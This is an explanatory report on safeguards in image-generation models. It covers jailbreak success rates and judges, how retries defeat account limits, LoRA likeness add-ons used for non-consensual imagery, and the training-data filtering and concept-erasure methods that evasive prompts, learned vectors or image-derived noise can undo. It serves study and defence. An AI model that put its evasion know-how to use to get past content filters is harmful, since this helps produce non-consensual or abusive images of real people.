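The gap between the last two columns shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. For each of the three models, human reviewers rejected more than a third of the successes that the AI judge had counted, even though the researchers had carefully tuned that judge. Judges common in earlier studies did worse. On DALL-E 3 images, the nudity detector NudeNet found just 8% of those that humans had identified as explicit. Another judge, InternVL2, found 79%, but only 35% of the images it flagged were explicit.

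When Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated earlier attacks and checked the results by hand or with the better judge, reported success rates of up to about 30% fell to nearly zero. This casts doubt on many published bypass rates, although the reviewers belonged to the research team, the reproductions may have been imperfect, and the services may have improved since the original studies. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which tests a defense on four open-weight models, also uses NudeNet as one of its judges. NudeNet may do better there, since models without filters tend to produce more obvious nudity.

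### What happens after twenty tries

A rate per attempt makes the risk look smaller than it is, because a refused user can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
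| 13% | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

At 3%, a user with 20 attempts would succeed almost half the time. At 13%, failure would be unusual.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so a calculation that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Someone who keeps sending nearly the same request will often get the same refusal. In an extreme case, 13% of approaches might always work and the other 87% never work. A user who picked one approach at random and repeated it 20 times would then still have a 13% chance of success.

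Users can also learn from refusals and improve their later attempts. In the *RISE* study, success rates on DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-2 more than doubled once the software concentrated on its best approaches. People can share what they find, so the next person may need only one attempt. But the company can fix a weakness once it notices it, and a request that previously worked may then fail for everyone.

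Jailbreak success rates from single attempts may not rank models correctly. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested general AI models from several companies with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. The study did not cover image generation, but image services increasingly work through conversation too.

Account limits reduce the number of attempts a user can make. Suppose a service suspends an account after five blocked requests, and every failed attempt is blocked. With a 3% success rate per attempt, the chance of getting a forbidden picture before suspension would be 14%, compared with 46% for 20 attempts. But a user with four accounts would still get 20 attempts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

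Some failed attempts also produce a harmless picture rather than a block, and these wouldn't count towards the limit. In OpenAI's September test of its Sunburst model, moderation blocked 89.1% of sexual requests but only 21.9% of adversarial requests overall. At those rates, a user would reach five blocks after an average of about six sexual requests, or about 23 adversarial requests of all kinds. The limit would therefore work best for sexual content, where the filters are already most active.

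A fixed limit would catch innocent users as well. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests, an illustrator who makes 500 of them can expect five blocks. Companies therefore have to consider how often the blocks occur and what the user was asking for. OpenAI says it combines automated and human review and suspends some accounts for continued biological misuse, but neither of its two image system cards describes a comparable process for sexual images.

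### How well the defenses hold up

Companies can retrain filters on the requests that got past them. They can also use a checker that considers the words, the uploaded pictures and the earlier conversation together, or run several filters that tend to make different mistakes. These measures address the causes of jailbreaks, so there is good reason to expect them to help, but it is harder to say how much they help against someone who changes their requests to get around them.

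OpenAI says it keeps training its safety checker in response to feedback. Its September card also lists a safeguard that was not on the April list, which analyzes uploaded images and requests together and is meant to detect malicious edits. This addresses the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in an older OpenAI model.

With Sunburst, the share of requests that led to an unsafe picture fell from 2.08% to 1.64% in a category that includes both jailbreak attempts and compromising pictures of real people. This drop is small and could be due to chance. OpenAI also used a fixed set of requests, so nobody reworded the ones that the new safeguards refused.

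Checking the whole conversation should help catch a series of edits that are harmless individually but together produce a harmful image, because a checker could compare the latest image with the first and assess what the edits are leading to. OpenAI's system cards don't report separate results for a series of edits.

The evidence for layering filters is stronger. In OpenAI's April test, the two filters together missed only 3.9% of the forbidden pictures, far fewer than either missed alone. But that test also used fixed requests, whereas a determined user can search for requests that get past both filters. Layering makes such requests rarer, but the miss rate may be higher than 3.9% against such a user.

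An experiment by Kharlapenko and colleagues shows how much adaptation can matter. They ran an open-weight FLUX.2 model behind OpenAI's moderation tool and changed only the threshold for blocking. Two older attack programs, trained against a lenient threshold, succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of images at that setting. At a much stricter threshold, both success rates fell to zero, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the filter was completely successful.

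The researchers' own software, which adapted to the strict setting, still succeeded on about 2.9% of requests in a small trial. That figure comes from an AI judge and counts requests with three images each, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but it is clearly above zero. The strict threshold would also block many lawful pictures, though this experiment did not measure how many.

Old attacks often fail against new systems for the same reason. The researchers tried 2,048 requests another team had developed against an early Stable Diffusion model with filters on newer services. By the AI judge's count, 0.8% worked on DALL-E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. New searches still found requests that worked on each of them.

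The best sign of progress is that, with the same search budget and human review, an attacker who could adapt succeeded about a quarter as often on GPT-Image-2 as on DALL-E 3 (3.3% versus 13.3%). We can't tell from this comparison which safeguard was responsible, because the image models themselves also differ. If an account limit allowed only five attempts and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% on DALL-E 3 and 15% on GPT-Image-2.

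## How does fine-tuning adapt a model to prohibited content?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a plain request may work afterwards, whereas someone using a jailbreak has to get past the filters for every picture. Most fine-tuning is harmless. For example, an illustrator might train a model on her own watercolors, or a pottery might train one on photographs of its teapots. But the method works just as well on photographs of a person who has not consented to their use.

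### Why a few pictures are enough

In its original training, a model learns everything from scratch, including how light falls, what hands look like and which words go with which things. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode all this. The model can already draw a teapot on a sunlit table. To draw a particular pottery's teapots, it only has to learn the shape of the spout and the color of the glaze, which it can do from a few dozen photographs. The training program still adds noise to pictures and corrects the model's predictions, but the corrections are small because the predictions are already nearly right.

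Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, though, and produces a new file as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method for language models, low-rank adaptation, which people now use widely with image models too. Much of a neural network consists of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. If $W$ is one of these matrices and $x$ is the vector it receives, the original model computes $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ in place and learns a small addition, $BA$:

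$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Suppose $W$ is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ is 1,024 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,024. Each holds 8,192 numbers, so training adjusts 16,384 in total, one sixty-fourth as many as $W$ holds.

This saving limits what the addition can do. $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers, each measuring how well the input matches a learned pattern, and $B$ turns those numbers into an adjustment to the output. The addition can therefore change each matrix's output in only eight independent directions. That would hardly be enough to learn to draw from scratch, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model requires only simple changes, and their experiments supported this. For GPT-3, a large language model, LoRA cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

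Anyone who already has the base model needs only the small add-on file. Users can add $BA$ to the weights, subtract it to restore the original model, or swap in a different add-on. This makes add-ons easy to publish and collect.

### Likenesses, new content and accidents

A likeness add-on teaches the model what one person looks like. An actor might commission one to license her own image. The training photographs can be ordinary, and the base model supplies the clothes, the setting and the pose. If the base model can also draw nude bodies, it may be able to put the actor's face on one, even though no training photograph showed her undressed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a few dozen pictures, a consumer-grade computer and well under an hour can be enough to make one of these add-ons.

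Other add-ons teach a model to generate a type of content, regardless of who appears in it. A botanist could use one to improve a model's drawings of rare orchids. Someone else could use one to restore a model's ability to generate pornography after its developer had filtered pornography out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can always undo such filtering, but that filtering at least forces people to do the extra work.

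The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that many people won't bother to retrain a filtered model. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on data that included pornography, then filtered adult content out of the training data for the 2.x versions. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the largest site for sharing adult image models, they found 37,075 variants of 1.x tagged as adult and only 186 of 2.x. Ordinary variants also became scarce, falling from roughly 76,000 to 930, based on the ratios the researchers report. The adult share fell only by about half, from 33% to 17%. Because the unfiltered model was still available, people could easily abandon the filtered one instead of retraining it, and they seem to have done so.

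Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) described how content that developers had suppressed could return after training on harmless pictures. In *SPQR* (2025), Alam, Saadi and colleagues tested this more broadly. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that eleven concept-erasure methods had made safer, and fine-tuned each on ordinary captioned photographs. They then requested nudity, violence and other harmful content, and used two image classifiers to compare the results from before and after fine-tuning.

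Many of the models started producing suppressed content again, and the usual quality checks did not detect this. For all eleven methods, the pictures matched their captions as well as before or better, and looked more like real photographs. A company that adapted a model for a customer and checked only these measures would conclude that the adaptation had succeeded.

LoRA did less damage than retraining all the weights for six of the eleven methods and more damage for four. The LoRA runs were also much shorter, so the smaller damage may not be due to LoRA itself. On average, captions in other languages weakened nine of the eleven methods more than the general English captions did. Some of the published robustness scores do not seem to match the formula that Alam and colleagues give, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

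Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that parts of erased models drifted back towards the original during unrelated fine-tuning, so erasure apparently leaves much of the original model's structure in place. This is a reason for companies that fine-tune models to repeat their safety tests after every round of training, even when the new pictures are harmless.

### How add-ons combine

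A user can apply two LoRA add-ons at once by adding both corrections to the same matrix:

$$h = Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

A user can combine an add-on trained on a company's cartoon mascot with one trained on old woodcuts to produce a woodcut of the mascot, even though neither add-on's creator included such an image in the training pictures. The result may be muddled, because both add-ons change the same parts of the network and can interfere with each other.

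The same thing can happen with a likeness add-on trained on clothed photographs and a content add-on trained on consenting adult performers. Testing either file separately may reveal nothing unlawful, but together they could produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A user can also produce NCII with only a likeness add-on by applying it to a base model that someone else has already adapted for pornography.

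A site can't solve this by testing combinations, so it has to make rules about individual files. If it hosts 1,000 likeness add-ons and 100 adult ones, those 1,100 files form 100,000 possible pairs, and users can also combine them with files from elsewhere. Banning every add-on that depicts a real person would remove the likeness file from each pair, but it would also remove add-ons made for satire or with the subject's consent.

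### What people make and download

To measure how common likeness variants had become by the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 model variants on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of real people. These variants had 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

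The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely downloaded ones. They judged from the names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women.

| | Stable Diffusion variants | FLUX variants |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Meant to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
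| Sexual purpose evident from the name | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |

FLUX had been available only since August 2024. By December, 44% of the new FLUX add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

These figures count files and downloads, so they don't measure how many abusive pictures people made. Someone can download dozens of files and never use them, or make thousands of pictures with one. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred purpose from what uploaders wrote. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "nude", but 4,998 carried "sexy". At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban the models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason not to state a sexual purpose openly.

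Requests for new models are more direct evidence of what people want. Civitai let users offer small payments, called bounties, to anyone who made what they asked for. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyzed all 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for LoRA add-ons, which the buyer could keep using and sharing. Requests for adult content made up 48% of the total and were becoming more common.

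Real people were the subject of 323 requests, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but people can later use a likeness add-on to make sexual images even if it was requested with innocent sample pictures.

Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern on Civitai and an archive of its files as on Reddit. Among ten families of video models, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the adult search hits but 41% of the ordinary ones. Mochi 1 accounted for 14% of the ordinary hits but less than 1% of the adult ones. People who want adult content evidently concentrate on a few models.

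### Screening a fine-tuning job

Some companies use their own computers to fine-tune models for customers. Before training starts, such a company can check the training pictures against hashes of known CSAM and run classifiers on the rest. Testing the finished model would let it notice the accidental damage that Alam and colleagues describe. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, it can also screen every later request and generated picture.

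Civitai lets users train LoRA add-ons as well as share files. Kamachee and colleagues cite its report that users trained 446,000 add-ons with its tools in 2024. That is more than 1,200 a day, so most of the checking would have to be automated.

Likenesses are the hardest case for such checks, because ordinary photographs of a woman don't show whether she agreed to the training. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties whose posters said they were the subject or married to the subject. One poster said so only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request, and nobody could check the claim. A service could require the subject to appear in a live video before training begins, though this would be less convenient and less private.

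None of this affects people who train at home.

### What a license can do

A license applies to every copy of a model's weights, but it only works if people obey it. Kamachee and colleagues read the licenses of the ten video model families and found that five prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery. Two of those five were especially popular for adult content, as were two of the five without the prohibition. The prohibition made no visible difference to this popularity, although ten model families are too few to rule out a small effect.

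A license probably has more force against a company that builds a product on the model than against an anonymous user, because the company can be identified and located and has something to lose.

Developers also said little about what they had done besides writing a license. None of the ten reported testing whether fine-tuning could make the model produce sexual content. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model, because modified copies account for much of the misuse.

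### What model-sharing sites can check

Sharing sites can refuse files, remove them and ban uploaders. Banning could be efficient because Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants. However, about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

A site first has to know what an add-on does, which is hard to tell from the file because it contains only numbers. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that sites still rely heavily on uploaders' own descriptions, tags and sample pictures. It proposes working out from the add-on itself what its maker trained it to generate. *LoRAShield* (2025) instead proposes that the site edit an add-on's weights before sharing it, so that it keeps its lawful use but resists harmful ones. Both methods could help a site that wants to enforce its rules, but they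 can't affect copies that people exchange elsewhere.

Rules also work only if they are enforced. Civitai prohibited bounties for models of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties afterwards. The site also displayed a notice on some bounties that only non-sexual, non-commercial images of the person were allowed. This notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual bounties for real people but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

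Civitai seems to have enforced its rules on CSAM more actively. Hawkins and colleagues report that the site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for such material, and they found no models there designed to make realistic pictures of minors. They searched names and descriptions, so they could have missed disguised models.

### What happened after the bans of 2025

In April 2025 Civitai stopped users from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*, from the technology news site 404 Media. The changes didn't satisfy its payment processor, and the site lost credit card payments from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals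 Major Blow* attributes the ban to pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. A competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under payment pressure, and called the restrictions temporary.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. But the company had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short period before removal, and users organized to save copies. They moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

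The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users needed a separate index that linked each deleted file to its copy. 404 Media traced the copies by combining that index with the researchers' list of deleted models, which included a hash for each file. Hugging Face could presumably have searched for the same hashes, at least to find unaltered files. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

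Hugging Face's rules were ambiguous about likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that the likeness models they found probably broke it. But 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models.

The 5,000 copies amount to about a tenth of the deletions. The share that survived is probably higher, because 404 Media counted copies on only one site and people could have kept others privately. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored to harmful uses, found that many of these models moved suddenly from Civitai to a less-moderated site right after the April rules. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rules caused the move.

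In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with NCII or CSAM. They found more than 29,000 models, most on Civitai. This suggests that plenty of public adult content was still available to combine with a private likeness add-on. It doesn't show that the ban failed, because some of the terms have innocent uses and an adult model need not depict a real person.

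The ban removed tens of thousands of files from the place where most people looked for them and made many of the surviving copies harder to find. It is unknown whether people made fewer abusive pictures as a result, because these studies only counted files.

### The case for open weights

The surest way to prevent this misuse would be to stop releasing weights, but that would also prevent much lawful work. Of the 15,349 variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, about 84% neither depicted a real person nor advertised a sexual purpose. An artist can adapt an open-weight model to her style without sending her pictures to a company. A small firm can build a product on one without depending on a competitor's prices and rules. Some adults also want to make sexual images with everyone's consent, and this requires much the same model abilities as making them without consent.

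Downloadable models also help outside researchers. Downloading let Rando and colleagues reverse-engineer Stable Diffusion's filter and let Alam and colleagues retrain eleven erased models. With a hosted model, the company decides what outsiders can examine.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as Photoshop. It found the evidence in a 2023 study of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) services incomplete by this standard, because the study linked the services' growth to open models but did not compare those models with the alternatives.

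The evidence for added risk is stronger now. Faking a convincing picture in Photoshop took skill and time, whereas a likeness add-on lets someone with neither make as many as they like. The 14.9 million downloads show that people wanted these files. It is unclear how much abuse would have happened without open weights, but the misuse of Grok, a hosted model, shows that there would have been some.

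Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards on new open-weight models are pointless because older, unprotected ones will always be available. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles may stop them. The researchers compare this to digital piracy, citing a finding that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined users could still find the copies.

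The rapid adoption of FLUX also counts against the argument. When FLUX came out in August 2024, people immediately began making likeness variants of it, even though Stable Diffusion was still available and already had thousands. If users keep moving to better models, the safeguards in each new model matter, even though the old models remain available.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the harm substantially without giving up open weights. They suggest, among other things, releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service that includes fine-tuning, watch what customers try to make, and fix the weaknesses it finds before publishing the weights. This would be harder on small developers and universities, which may not have the money to run a hosted service.

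## Can prohibited content be kept out of the model itself?

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its content filters, so developers also try to keep prohibited content out of the weights. They can remove it from the training data, alter a trained model so that it stops producing such content, or prepare the weights to withstand later fine-tuning. All three methods make prohibited images harder to produce, but each can fail, and none is guaranteed to stop someone who has the weights and deliberately retrains them.

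### Removing pictures before training

Developers can filter the training data before they train the model. They check the collected files against hashes of known abuse images, run classifiers over the rest, and delete whatever these tools flag. Users can't switch this safeguard off, because the finished model contains no separate filter.

The best-known failure involves LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. Stability AI's first Stable Diffusion models were trained on images from these links. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that it suspected linked to CSAM, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and, in 2024, published a cleaned version.

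Fewer than one in a million entries were suspected of being illegal, which shows how easily such material can go unnoticed in a collection this large. Removing them was necessary because the pictures record real abuse, but it would not have made the models safe. A model might still combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography.

People often want an image model to combine things. A thousand subjects and a thousand settings make a million pairs, and no collection of photographs covers them all, so the model has to learn subjects and settings separately and combine them on request.

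To keep a model from combining childhood and nudity, developers have to remove at least one of the two from the training data. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Other developers, such as Black Forest Labs, remove the pornography.

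### A test with children wearing glasses

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested what happens when developers remove pictures of children from the training data. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, with "child" as the filtered concept and "wearing glasses" in place of sexual content.

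The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best one found 93.9% of them but also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. In a dataset of 2 billion images, about 7% of which showed children, it would miss roughly 8.5 million pictures of children.

The researchers then trained models from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x. They used two datasets, one with 2.3 million general pictures and one with 34 million pictures containing faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those left after filtering. The filter missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one. Human raters judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

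Both filtered models could still produce such pictures. A user would need 12 attempts with the model trained on the smaller dataset, and 9 with the other, for a 95% chance of getting at least one. This implies that between 22% and 31% of attempts succeeded. Software that automatically improved the requests cut the number of attempts needed to 9 and 7.

Filtering did make the children look older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models, perhaps because the filter missed more teenagers than small children. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children lowered the average age to 10 or 11, and a user then needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. When the researchers fitted the models to one particular child's likeness, filtering made no measurable difference.

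A better filter would help, but only up to a point. To find out what perfect filtering could achieve, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that the model could not have seen because it appeared after Stability AI had trained the model. None of the requests they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, a combination they had not set out to teach.

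They conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. The conclusion about hosted models depends on how well glasses stand in for nudity. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs and change a picture much less than nudity does, so the real combination might be harder for a filtered model to produce. But the test models were small by commercial standards. Filtering a larger dataset would miss more pictures of children, and a more capable model would probably combine concepts better.

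"None" seems slightly too strong for open-weight models, because someone still has to do the fine-tuning. As the last section described, people made far fewer adult variants of Stable Diffusion 2.x, which had filtered training data, than of the unfiltered 1.x versions. But they avoided 2.x because it was less convenient, and people who seek out CSAM already go to much more trouble than that to get it.

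Filtering also harmed the models' ability to draw lawful images. After filtering, the model trained on faces was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had shown children. Requests for a "mother" produced older women, and the model trained on faces also drew women as paintings or in other stylized forms more often than its unfiltered counterpart. A standard measure of image quality reflected almost none of these changes. When the researchers tried filters that wrongly flagged fewer pictures, some of these side effects disappeared but new ones appeared.

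Removing more images from the training data would make the model safer but less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier project that deleted every picture of a person from its training data. Its developers then could not get the model to draw people at all, and few customers would want a model with that limit.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, and *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes it as often ineffective because models combine concepts. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of the finished model.

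Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an influential method from 2023, reverses a technique that most image models use to follow requests more closely. At each denoising step, the program obtains two noise predictions from the network, one with the caption and one without. The difference between them is the caption's influence, and the program exaggerates it to make the picture match the request. ESD trains the network to do the opposite for one forbidden concept. Li and colleagues give the training target in a form that simplifies to

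$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $c$ is the forbidden concept, written as a caption. The original weights, $\theta_0$, stay fixed. The term $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t)$ is the noise the original model predicts without a caption, and $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c)$ is what it predicts when asked for $c$. The positive number $\eta$ sets how strongly to push away from the concept. Training then adjusts a copy of the weights, $\theta$, to minimize

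$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon^*\|^2$$

Suppose, for one number in the latent grid, the original model predicts 0.2 without a caption and 0.5 when asked for the concept. The concept's influence is the difference, 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so a request for the concept now moves the picture away from it. The original model supplies all the targets, so developers don't have to collect forbidden pictures.

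However, the objective changes how the model responds to a particular caption, so the training may not have affected other inputs that lead to the same picture.

Zheng and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that many methods train on latents the original model would produce. Once the weights change, the denoising loop passes through different latents, which the training may not have covered. Their method, OPSD-Erase, runs the altered model's own loop and corrects it at each latent it reaches. The correct step for a forbidden request is the one the original model would take for a safe request, while unrelated requests keep the original model's usual step.

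This worked well against typed requests. On a set of real users' prompts, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that a detector flagged as sexual fell from 34.7% to 0.5%. On four sets of evasive prompts, the share fell from 57–83% to 2% or less. On Z-Image, a newer flow-matching model, the share for users' prompts fell from 10.6% to 1.1%.

### Changing the weights with a formula

Closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly, without repeated rounds of training. Many of them edit the cross-attention layers, through which the request guides the picture. In these layers, each word contributes a "value" vector, $v$, that carries its content. If the unit vector $e$ points in the direction of the forbidden concept, an edit can remove that direction from every value vector:

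$$v' = v - (e \cdot v)\,e$$

For example, if $v$ is (3, 4) and $e$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), with the first component removed and the second unchanged.

Concepts are hard to remove separately because they share directions. The vector for "nude" presumably overlaps with the one for "person", so removing the first can damage the second. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) addresses this with a method called PARSE. PARSE searches the model's vocabulary for words that steer the denoising loop towards the forbidden concept and treats the remaining words as ones to keep. Before editing, it finds what the forbidden directions share with the words to keep and subtracts it from those directions. It then searches for inputs that still bring the concept back and removes their directions too, unless this would harm the words to keep.

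### Training against evasive requests

Some erasure methods train the model against attacks. AdvUnlearn, for instance, repeatedly searches for prompts that bring the erased concept back and trains the model to resist them. This training is slow and tends to make ordinary pictures worse.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, found an approach that needs less computation and changes only the text encoder. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the forbidden concept. A second, small network learned to use the encoder's output to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. Another term in the training objective kept the encoder's output for the safe prompts close to the original. Training on 250 pairs took five seconds.

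On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the rate at which evasive prompts produced nudity from 92.6% to 1.1%, averaged over three test sets. AdvUnlearn's average was 1.4% and ESD's was 32.6%. TEA was less effective on the larger and newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, but the two other methods tested on that model left it at about 25%.

TEA doesn't change the part of the model that draws the picture, which can presumably still draw everything it could before. The protection depends on the request passing through the altered encoder as ordinary text. Saha and colleagues show how much the form of the input can matter for other methods. They tested nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with direct requests, evasive wording and learned vectors. A learned vector is an input that software finds by optimization and uses in place of a dictionary word. The table shows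 how often each kind of input succeeded.

| Model | Direct requests | Evasive wording | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| ESD | 4.2% | 44.2% | 86.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.2% | 5.4% | 67.7% |
| PARSE | 2.1% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

The three altered models look almost equally safe when tested only with direct requests. AdvUnlearn also withstood evasive wording, which it had been trained on, but largely failed against learned vectors. PARSE withstood both. However, PARSE uses learned vectors to find the inputs it should block, so this test resembled how PARSE was prepared, and a new kind of attack might work better against it.

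The same method can also score very differently in two studies. Zheng and colleagues list a success rate of 82.7% against ESD for a set of evasive prompts called P4D, while Farashah and colleagues list 26.1% for a set with the same name. The studies may have used different prompts, versions of ESD or nudity detector settings. Rankings within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

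Even the random starting noise can affect the result. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that models altered with ESD or with Receler, another erasure method, can suppress a concept with one starting noise and produce it with another. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model may therefore pass a test that uses one fixed starting noise and remain unsafe with others. Users who generate several images get new noise each time, so they could produce the erased concept without trying to evade the safeguard.

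### When the starting point is a picture

Weng and colleagues tested whether erasure removes a concept or only breaks its connection to words. They used ESD, UCE (a closed-form method) and Receler (which trains against evasive prompts) to erase ten everyday things, such as cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often the erased thing reappeared. The learned vectors and image-derived noise in these tests came from the altered model, which requires access to its weights.

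| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Evasive prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned vectors | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise derived from a picture, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The erased concepts came back so often that the altered models must have kept most of what they needed to draw them. The researchers then prepared the same inputs on the original model, without access to the altered weights. Learned vectors worked much less often this way, but noise derived from a picture still brought the concept back 57% to 95% of the time.

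The result in the last row of the table is less worrying than it looks for some kinds of misuse. The researchers got an airplane by starting from a picture of one, so the model was partly reconstructing what was already there. A photograph of a clothed coworker contains no nude body to reconstruct. The result is more worrying when someone already has an abusive image and wants to make variations of it.

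The researchers also developed a partial repair. During denoising, their software finds the region of the picture most closely connected with the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. This reduced the rates in the last row to between 35% and 54%. But the repair is separate from the model's weights, so it suits a hosted service better than a downloaded copy.

### Preparing for later fine-tuning

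Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken erasure by accident, as the last section described. To measure how much, Li and colleagues erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each altered model to draw one particular dog from four photographs, a task unrelated to the erased concept.

Two of the methods they compared aim to survive this. ResAlign, from 2025, simulates fine-tuning while the erasure is still under way. In simplified form, such a method looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

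$$L_{\text{erase}}(A(\theta)) + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

$A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. $L_{\text{erase}}$ is large if the forbidden concept has returned after that fine-tuning, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is large if the model has become worse at lawful pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Ordinary erasure would use $\theta$ in the first term, so it would check the model only as released. ResAlign varies the simulated fine-tuning because its developers can't know how users will fine-tune the model.

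The researchers' own method, SHACE, makes changes where they tend to survive. Attention layers consist of many parallel units called heads. Some heads hardly change during fine-tuning, and in altered models these heads tend to drift back towards their original behavior. SHACE identifies 30 such heads and makes the erasure changes elsewhere. The table shows the results for nudity before and after the model learned the dog.

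| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Evasive prompts, before | Evasive prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
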